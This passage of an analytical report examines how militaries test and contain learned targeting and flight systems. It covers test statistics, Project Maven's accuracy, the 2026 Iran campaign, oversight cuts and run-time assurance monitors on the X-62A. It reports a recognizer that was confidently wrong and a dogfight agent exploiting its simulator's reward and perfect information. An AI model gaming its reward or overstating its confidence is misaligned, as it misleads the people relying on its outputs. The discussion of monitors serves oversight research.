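Researchers have also predicted at least one failure by examining a network's internals. Li and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied how a language model performs a counting task. From the model's attention patterns, they proposed a specific way to make it fail and used this to build the equivalent of a visual illusion. A safety analyst would like to do the same for a recognizer, but this case concerned one narrow task that the researchers had already studied in detail.

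For radar, researchers found the background cue with much simpler tools, such as masking parts of the image. Examining neurons could help with cues that a mask can't isolate. If a neuron responded to only one of several T-72s, engineers would have reason to suspect that the network had learned the peculiarities of that vehicle. They could then test the network on images of other T-72s. Inspection would contribute to a hazard analysis by giving engineers an idea for a test they might not otherwise have had, even if the idea turned out to be wrong.

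Examining a trained network can't yet support the claim that a recognizer has no serious failure modes beyond those already found, and leading researchers are not concentrating on making that possible. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more attention to uses that could improve safety soon, including monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. Tracing causes is most useful after an accident, when investigators already know which failure they have to explain.

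A blind trial would make the case for inspection much stronger. One team would list a recognizer's likely failures from its weights, and another would then test it on new vehicles, terrain and weather. The trial would have to count the failures the first team missed as well as those it predicted. The engineer with the two amplifiers could leave 28 failure modes unexamined because experience showed how rarely they occurred. Nobody has a similar figure for the failures that remain after an analyst has inspected a network.

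## What can testing establish, and what have military tests shown?

Testing can provide some information that inspection can't. If engineers test a recognizer on a large enough random sample of the inputs it will handle in use and it never fails, they can put an upper limit on how often it will fail, even if they don't know what those failures will be. This limit serves the same purpose as the amplifier analyst's experience.

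### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a recognizer fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this falls to 5% once p × n reaches about 3. After n clean trials, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a test of that length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

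At ten flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than eight years. Engineers can test a recognizer on stored images much faster, but the trials have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, nearly all of them showing the same few vehicles. If 30,000 images come from 300 flights, and the recognizer gets each flight's images either all right or all wrong, the engineers have only 300 independent trials and a limit of 1%.

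If the recognizer fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the engineers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Most development teams would rather fix the fault. In conventional code, a programmer can change one line, and a reviewer can argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. Retraining a network on the image it got wrong can change every weight, so the count of clean trials goes back to zero. The engineers also can't reuse that image as an independent trial, because the network has learned from it.

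### When the missions change

The limit holds for one mix of conditions as well as one set of weights. Shaya's radar network was wrong on 3.2% of images from familiar scenes and 77.2% of images from new ones. If 5% of missions move to new scenes, its total error rate becomes

0.95 × 3.2% + 0.05 × 77.2% ≈ 6.9%

The error rate more than doubles, and over half of all errors now come from 5% of the missions.

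Shaya measured both error rates, but a weapons program often has no error rate for the new scenes. Suppose a recognizer has completed 30,000 trials without a failure, and 1% of its missions will take place in conditions the trials did not cover. The engineers have to allow for it failing on all of those missions, which raises the upper limit on its overall failure rate to about 1%, a hundred times the limit the trials alone seemed to support. Another 30,000 trials in the old conditions would hardly lower that limit.

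An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. If the enemy discovers that the recognizer fails in woodland and moves its vehicles there, the relevant error rate is closer to 77.2% than to 6.9%.

Testers can search for weaknesses as an enemy would, but if they find none, they can't use the 3/n rule, because they did not sample the weapon's missions at random. A weapons program needs both this kind of search and tests on randomly sampled missions. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur.

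### Weighting errors by expected use

The most developed way to deal with a changing mix is to estimate reliability from an operational profile. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a version for learned classifiers in 2021. It was extended by Dong and colleagues, who include Zhao and two researchers at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. For each cell they estimate how often the system will meet such inputs in service, and what share of them the network gets wrong. The chance of an error on a random input is then

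P(error) = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (share of cell i that the network gets wrong)

A verifier would not certify a cell that contained even one wrong answer. Dong and colleagues instead count a rare wrong answer as a small risk, arguing that every practical application tolerates some risk.

With three broad conditions in place of tiny cells, and invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

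| Condition | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Dusk | 25% | 0.4% | 0.10% |
| Snow | 5% | 4% | 0.20% |

The total is 0.37%. If the next campaign is 35% clear days, 15% dusk and 50% snow, the engineers can recalculate it as 2.1% without running another test. The old results therefore remain useful in a new theater if it has only conditions the engineers have already measured. The engineers can also use the calculation to decide where to focus their work, since snow accounts for more than half of the original total.

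But the table has no row for a condition nobody thought of, and a retrained network needs a new column of error rates. Real images also have too many cells to check. Dong and colleagues handle this by sampling and by compressing the images with another network, so engineers have to trust a second learned component.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and a health-care application, none of which involved an enemy. For a weapon, the operational profile has to forecast wartime conditions. The method at least makes that forecast explicit, so a reviewer can object, for example, that snow should make up more than 5% of the profile. Dong and colleagues also suggest updating the estimates while the system is in use.

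### Project Maven in new places and bad weather

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its recognizers now feed the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence on one map. The recognizers' published accuracy varies widely.

About a week into the first combat trials, Project Maven's recognizer identified people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, gives figures for two countries, and Military Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

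| Conditions | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Overall | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Military Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Military Times |

People appeared against dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan and against green jungle in the Philippines. This difference fits the research on backgrounds, but it doesn't prove that the recognizers had learned to use the yellow ground, because people may be harder to see against jungle.

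The figures also don't form a trend, because they come from different dates and probably different tasks. Retellings of the Bloomberg data differ on whether the 60% refers to objects in general or only to tanks, and whether the lowest figure is for bad weather in general or only for snow. Without the analysts' score in the same weather, nobody can tell how much of the drop is specific to the software.

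A single accuracy figure also does not show how many errors are missed targets and how many are false alarms. Suppose a recognizer finds 60% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles, it reports 60 real tanks and 99 false ones, so most of its reports are wrong. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that the first algorithms sent to Somalia picked up everything and flickered on and off from frame to frame, and that analysts soon stopped using them. Later, one spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

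Maven's leaders expected the algorithm to be less accurate in new places. IBTimes UK quotes the project's director, Jack Shanahan, as saying that a real location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, which made it important to refine the algorithm in the first five days. But the leaders could not have predicted the size of the drop, from 70% to 30%, just by knowing that the training videos came from somewhere else.

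In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the early algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. The Americans collected more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and began to find targets. But an overnight schedule leaves little time for independent trials, and results on held-out images of the same column would be weak evidence of how well the algorithms recognize tanks elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the recognizers also struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

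Manson also reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded aboard the drones the Pentagon wants to pursue targets autonomously. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognize Chinese warships, and the algorithms could sometimes identify a destroyer. She attributes this failure partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to different drones, so the results do not reflect only how well the networks recognize ships.

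### A recognizer that was confidently wrong

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson described. An experimental target recognizer worked well with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that with the second sensor the recognizer was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident in its answers.

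The false confidence matters more than the low accuracy, because a program that sends only low-confidence images to a human could leave many of these mistakes unreviewed.

Simpson blamed the training data. The military often has plenty of images from one viewpoint and few from others, and it can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles at will. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. The account also doesn't say how many trials were run. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing an experiment with a second sensor. Even so, an analyst with the training plan could have seen that it contained no near-vertical images and asked for this test.

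### Dogfights and attack plans

Air-combat agents learn in simulators that reward them for winning, so their tactics depend on what the simulator allows. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, an agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It made close head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to practice against each other because they could collide. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors can't provide.

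An engineer who compared the simulator with real flying rules might have predicted that the simulator would reward such attacks, because the design specified both the reward and the information available to the agent. Finding out what the agent would do with imperfect sensors required another test.

The Air Force and DARPA later moved to real aircraft. In September 2023, an AI flew a modified F-16 against a human pilot in another F-16, with people aboard the AI's jet who could take over. According to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*, the military called the test a success but did not say which aircraft won. The public therefore can't tell how well the tactics carried over from simulation.

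The Air Force has been more open about software that plans attacks. Freedberg reports in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* that in a 2025 exercise called DASH-2, algorithms planned strikes on a set of targets about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example of such a mistake, in which the software assigned an infrared weapon to a target under cloud.

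Testing can lead to a lasting fix for an error like that. Once engineers know about it, they can write an ordinary rule that rejects infrared weapons when cloud covers the target. The rule will still work after the planner is retrained, but engineers have no such rule for telling a bus from a launcher.

### The 2026 Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 used AI-supported targeting on a much larger scale. US Central Command confirmed using a variety of AI tools but did not name Maven. Manson told Hendrix that her own reporting identified the Maven Smart System, including both computer vision and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the campaign hit about 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

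Accounts of the language model's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. In the podcast with Bateman, Manson says that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can assemble and rank a list of targets from existing intelligence without examining an image.

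The pace of the strikes is not evidence of accuracy, and AI's role in that pace is partly inferred. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the pace "seemingly enabled" by AI, and Manson notes that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI.

The public record also doesn't establish what part, if any, a model played in a mistaken strike. Military Times mentions a strike on a school in Minab while explaining why Ukrainian drone companies leave the final decision to a human. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence whether a model proposed the school as a target, ranked it or misread information about it. An old map, a misclassified image, a faulty summary or a human decision could lead to such a strike. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need records of each model's inputs and outputs and of what the people who approved the strike saw.

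Reviewers may have had little time to catch mistakes. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterward, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Manson warns that people are losing the ability to cross-check. But the campaign averaged only about 340 strikes a day, and many reviewers can work at once. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

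A campaign of 13,000 strikes could in principle provide the large sample that engineers lack. If someone independently checked every strike and found no misidentified targets, the 3/n rule would put the misidentification rate below about 1 in 4,300 for strikes of that kind. Such a check would measure the whole process, including the human reviewers, and would not give a separate failure rate for any model. The military has not published one.

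### What secrecy and selective reporting hide

Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Manson's interviews with the people who built and used it. A reviewer of her book in Lawfare found it hard to fathom how she obtained so much information. Outsiders rarely learn how many images a test used, where they came from, or what counted as a correct answer, so they can't estimate the uncertainty in the reported percentages.

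The military has a good reason to keep some of this secret. If it published a table of error rates by terrain and weather, an enemy could use the table to decide where to hide. But an independent analyst would need the same table to work out the error rate in a new theater.

Officials also choose which results to release, and this can mislead even if every figure is correct. Suppose 20 teams each test a recognizer that is right 60% of the time, each using 50 images. By luck alone, the best of the 20 scores will typically be about 73%. If only that team announces its result, the public will overestimate the recognizer's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

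Selection can also favor the publication of failures. Simpson described a bad result to make a point about training data, and reporters have reasons to prefer a striking failure. The published cases show that large drops in accuracy happen in military systems, but not how common they are, because nobody outside the government knows how many systems were tested without one.

### Who checks the tests

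People with security clearances can see test results that the public can't. Much of the evaluation of American weapons falls to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026).

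The office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's tables. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) gives the starting number as 126. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons. One of the units eliminated in the reorganization had handled emerging technologies.

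Staff told GAO that they had more programs to assess, including some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months and had less secure workspace for overseeing classified programs. GAO was describing weapons in general, not learned systems, and Scanlon notes that GAO did not confirm any case of a fielded weapon with an undetected problem. That is only mildly reassuring, because the office that might document such a problem had lost staff.

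GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) covers ten AI projects, each from a different part of the Pentagon, and automatic target recognition was among the uses examined. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO ran its survey from June to August 2025 and cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

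NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, while the other four had identified none. The teams that found risks aren't necessarily building more dangerous systems, since they may just have looked harder. Some projects were also at an early stage and might have had little to test.

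Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. If nobody monitors a recognizer after deployment, its developers may not learn that it is operating in more snow than they assumed in their operational profile until it makes a mistake too serious to overlook.

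## Can a weapon be made safe when its failure modes are unknown?

Engineers who can't list a network's failures, or test it long enough to show that failures are rare, can still limit what the network can do. They surround it with simpler parts meant to keep any mistake it makes from causing a mishap. For example, the missile's fire-control computer does not arm the warhead outside a confirmed area.

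### A monitor and a backup

The most developed version of this idea is run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it works:

1. A primary controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as a roll or a climb.
2. A monitor checks the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and works out whether the aircraft is about to lose its last chance of a safe recovery.
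3. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can bring the aircraft back to a safe condition, such as level flight.
4. A switching rule passes on the primary controller's commands while recovery remains possible and gives control to the backup just before it stops being possible.

The monitor can work without identifying why a command is dangerous, so its designers don't need a list of the ways a network can fail. The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System didn't need such a list for pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

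The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover, which are only some of the states that break no limit.

Engineers can calculate this smaller set for an aircraft diving toward an altitude floor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a simplified flight model in which an aircraft flies at speed V with its wings level and its nose θ degrees below the horizon. If it pulls up at N times the force of gravity, the dive angle shrinks at the rate g(N − cos θ)/V, while the aircraft loses height at the rate V sin θ. Dividing the second rate by the first and adding up the result until the aircraft is level gives

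height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(N − cos θ)/(N − 1)]

At 200 meters per second and 4 g, the aircraft loses about 180 meters recovering from a 30° dive and 630 meters from a 60° dive. If the floor is at 1,000 meters, the backup has to take over at 1,180 meters in the shallower dive and 1,630 meters in the steeper one, plus a margin for the delay before the aircraft responds. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so the engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining.

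The calculation does depend on the aircraft. If damage limits it to 3 g, it needs about 910 meters to recover from the steeper dive, and a monitor set for 4 g will switch 280 meters too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. They also ask "who checks the checker?", because engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup. Verifying them is usually much easier than verifying the primary controller, especially if the switching logic is simple.

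A simple rule can also be too cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that approximate the recoverable states by a fixed ellipsoid. The monitor can quickly check whether a state lies inside the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid leaves out some states from which the backup could still recover, so the monitor may take control from the network when it doesn't have to.

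### Learned agents in an F-16

The best military example is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that learned agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022. Some fought simulated opponents at close range and others beyond visual range.

The aircraft already had a protective system from the late 1990s, which its pilots call "safety trips". The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it installed the agents. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said every test flight counted as "low risk", meaning it was no more dangerous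 than ordinary flying in an F-16.

This arrangement made retraining much easier. An official told Edwards AFB that engineers could fly an agent, update it with the flight data, and fly the new version within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. They could not have done this if every new set of weights had needed 30,000 clean trials.

DARPA (2023) reported no major problems with the agents but some differences from the simulations. The engineers who designed the safety trips didn't have to predict those differences.

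Kohler reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) that in the 2023 dogfights against human pilots, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI. Kohler doesn't say how often the automatic trips intervened, so the flights are better evidence that the whole arrangement, including the safety pilots, was safe than that the agents were safe on their own.

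A sudden switch can disturb a maneuver, and Gray called the experience "disconcerting". Singletary and colleagues tested a smoother method on the same aircraft. Their system repeatedly simulates the backup maneuver from the aircraft's current state and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

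The constant β determines how early the blending begins. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot is in control, but as h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes full control. The backup maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

In September 2024 the X-62A completed all 14 tests over five flights, while a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The measured g-force still exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The filter does not depend on who gives the commands, so the tests are relevant to learned pilots too. However, the evidence with a learned pilot comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter that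 steered a simulated X-62A away from another aircraft while a network trained by reinforcement learning was flying.

All these systems protect the aircraft and its surroundings from a crash. DARPA's agents fought with simulated weapons, so no monitor had to distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner. The X-62A also carried a human who could take over, and a missile can't carry one.

Test flights are also easier to control than war, where an enemy will not respect any of the test's conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies hazard analysis to a planned test in which a neural network flies as wingman to another aircraft. The analysis covers only flights inside a test range, planned in advance and tried first in simulation, with a lead aircraft that maneuvers within reasonable limits.

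### Limits on place, time and target

A monitor can enforce a limit on anything it can measure without relying on the network. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends limits on how long an autonomous function runs, where it runs and how much control it has over the vehicle.

Limits on a weapon's search area and time can partly make up for not knowing its recognition network's error rate. Suppose three civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometer of a region. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometers for two hours encounters about 600 of them, while one that searches a single square kilometer for ten minutes encounters an average of 0.5. Even if the network mistakes every civilian vehicle for a launcher, the shorter mission produces an average of 0.5 mistakes. The longer mission would need an error rate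 of 1 in 1,200 or lower to do as well.

Half a mistake per mission is still far too many, so engineers would have to combine these limits with other safeguards. But they have replaced an error rate they can't measure in a new theater with a traffic count they might be able to measure. The count can be wrong too, for instance if families start to flee along the road being searched. The weapon will also find far fewer launchers in one square kilometer than in a hundred.

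Limits on the type of target are harder to enforce. According to the precepts guide, an autonomous function should engage only targets that an authorized human has defined in advance. The navigation system can check a target defined as the bridge at certain coordinates, but if the definition is "missile launchers", the weapon has to rely on its recognizer to identify them.

The guide also allows software to release a weapon without a human's consent at that moment if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. If the network then misclassifies a bus as a launcher, the software will treat the bus as meeting the criteria.

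To enforce the rule "never attack a civilian vehicle", a monitor would need a measurement that separates civilian vehicles from military ones, as altitude separates safe flight from a crash. No sensor measures this directly. A second network could estimate it, but might make the same mistakes as the network being monitored.

Simpler checks can still remove some of the mistakes. Suppose a weapon encounters 9,500 cars and 500 buses, and its network mistakes 1% of the cars (95) and 4% of the buses (20) for launchers. If a laser measures each vehicle's length and a fixed rule rejects anything shorter than eight meters, the weapon will no longer attack any of the 95 cars, whatever cues the network has learned. The 20 buses will pass because they are as long as launchers. A check for military radar signals would reject the buses too, but also every launcher whose radar was off.

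Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (2024), call such checks guardrails. Their definition covers software that blocks outputs that fall outside set parameters, as the length rule does, or that deviate from "an established ground truth". Testers have labels that supply this truth, but a weapon in flight has no label for the vehicle in front of it, so it can't use a guardrail that depends on ground truth to identify a bus.

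### Leaving the decision to a human

A program can also take authority away from the network by requiring an operator's approval, which lowers the function's software control category. The protection is strongest when the operator has information the network lacks, such as a radio report from someone near the vehicle. An operator who sees only the seeker's blurred image and the word "launcher" may repeat the network's mistake.

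The Department of Defense suggests dividing the work through what it calls a deterministic checkpoint. Ordinary software checks the autonomous function's plan against fixed bounds on place and time, which it can do reliably, then sends the plan and the result to an operator. The operator judges what the target is and makes the decision.

However, the guide uses "semi-autonomous" both for a weapon whose operator approves each decision as it arises and for one whose operator approves a set of targets in advance. The first operator has a chance to notice the bus. The second may have approved "launchers" hours earlier, and the network alone classifies objects as launchers.

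### When holding fire is dangerous

Run-time assurance needs a safe backup action. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle until it runs low on fuel. The obvious equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire. This usually works well in a planned strike on a parked launcher, because the attacker can try again later.

A ship under attack may not get another chance. Suppose that its radar detects an object that could be either a missile or an airliner, and that q is the probability that it is a missile. If the missile would kill 200 sailors and the airliner carries 150 people, the expected deaths are

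hold fire: 200q
fire: 150(1 − q)

Firing causes fewer expected deaths when q is above 150/350, or about 43%. No navy should decide by this calculation alone, because it also has legal and moral duties to the passengers. But neither firing nor holding fire is safe for every value of q, and the ship has to estimate q by identifying the object. A recognizer as overconfident as the one General Simpson described would be a dangerous source of that estimate.

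The precepts guide defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. Armed weapons are unsafe in transport but count as safe when the system is engaging a target. A monitor that must choose the safe state therefore has to detect correctly whether the ship is under attack. A missile already in flight poses a further problem, because it has to come down somewhere even if an operator calls off the attack.

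### What the rules ask for

American military rules do not prohibit learned components in safety-critical functions but provide no settled way to approve them. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an airworthiness advisory, warns that neural networks and similar functions typically do not meet all existing expectations for verifying safety-critical software. Programs may therefore need special architectures and a tailored set of standards, and should discuss both with Air Force experts early. The advisory does not specify an architecture or an amount of training data.

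The expectations come from a handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a post by lesliehenry1 on the Dayton Aerospace website, reports that a new edition came out on May 29, 2026. The new edition separates the checks that programs need before flight tests from those they need before operations. The advisory applies to every version of the handbook, so the new edition does not automatically replace the advisory.

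The revision of MIL-STD-882E has taken longer. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft successor, which called the standard's guidance on these technologies "woefully lacking". The draft included an unfinished criticality index for AI.

DeLuca's 2024 briefing for the Department of Defense shows that, besides reviewing the 62 gaps, the working group still had to consider whether non-government standards could replace all or part of MIL-STD-882E. If the department kept the standard, the Air Force would revise it in stages, first as 882F and then as 882G. In May 2026 AEDC's safety rules still cited 882E with Change 1, and 882F does not appear to have come out since.

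The unmanned-systems precepts rely much more on containment. Besides limits and checkpoints, the Department of Defense recommends an abort function, a way for operators to switch off learning, and validation of any newly learned behavior before it can affect safety. Programs that depart from these recommendations should record their engineering reasons. The department acknowledges that finite testing may not reveal every outcome and that its mitigations will not prevent every mishap.

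Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, relies more on testing. The 2012 edition, as described in the precepts guide, required rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic operational tests. The January 2023 edition requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further input from an operator.

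A 2024 manual for testers, DoDM 5000.101, requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data and introduces "data cards" to document data sets (Courtney 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). But each military service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certifies a model, the Navy does not even have to look at the Air Force's evidence.

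*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office, would organize such evidence into an assurance case. Developers would use the case to argue that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". The evidence would include where the training data came from, and developers would check the system again after fielding. The framework lets developers choose how to assess risk, so the developer of a target recognizer would still have to find its failure modes.

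Britain's defense policy on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) draws on it for a combination of hazard analysis, performance and data requirements, choices about how the model learns, and verification. For aircraft, the authority recommends models that stay fixed after training and work only within a defined range of conditions. It also recommends conventional safety monitors and designs that make safety depend less on the learned part.

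The authority considers it infeasible to test a learned component in all foreseeable conditions, so it tells developers to expect anomalous behavior and guard against it. If the component replaces a person or ordinary software, the developer may be able to argue that it performs at least as well. To make this argument, the developer needs good measurements of both but does not need a list of failure modes.

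Civil aviation has developed learning assurance, which means controlling and documenting how a model learns. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard that covers only models trained offline on labeled data. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning are left to a second edition. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard for components that need an assurance level above C. Levels A and B are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so the draft excludes the functions that most resemble choosing a target. The committees planned to publish the first edition in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot.

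The documents differ in their main demands:

| Document | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Current standard | Hazards derived from functions and design |
| Air Force advisory | Advice | Architecture and standards agreed for each program |
| Unmanned-systems precepts | Guidance | Containment |
| Directive 3000.09 | Policy | Testing, human judgment and limits on engagements |
| DoDM 5000.101 | Test manual | Evidence about data and performance |
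| JSP 936 and the British aviation notice | Policy and guidance | Hazard analysis, evidence about data and training, and containment |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in August 2025 | Evidence about data and training, with a cap on criticality |

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In his memorandum, quoted by Courtney, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also called for AI vendors' latest models to be available within 30 days of public release, although authorizing new software to run on military networks routinely takes three to six months.

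The memorandum also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. On its face, these could include military standards, manuals and directives. The board can't waive requirements set by Congress, which include a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance and testing.

Hegseth's argument resembles the case against always holding fire, because delay can also lead to deaths if an enemy fields better weapons first. But anyone comparing that risk with the risk of fielding new systems needs some idea of how often those systems will fail in war, and the Pentagon seldom knows this in advance for a target recognizer in a new theater.

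NPR reports that AI researchers and international organizations have long called for strict regulation of AI in weapons that could become unpredictable or operate with little human control. They argue that such weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and make wars escalate quickly. The Pentagon has few people to address these concerns. In 2023, its Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 only three positions were filled, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

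Fast updates conflict less with safety when a monitor covers the hazard. Engineers could replace the X-62A's agents within hours because the safety trips stayed the same. No comparable monitor exists for mistaken identity, so each new target recognizer needs new tests. If a program replaced its recognizer every 30 days, it would have 30 days to show that each version fails less than once in 10,000 cases. That would take 1,000 independent trials a day without a failure.
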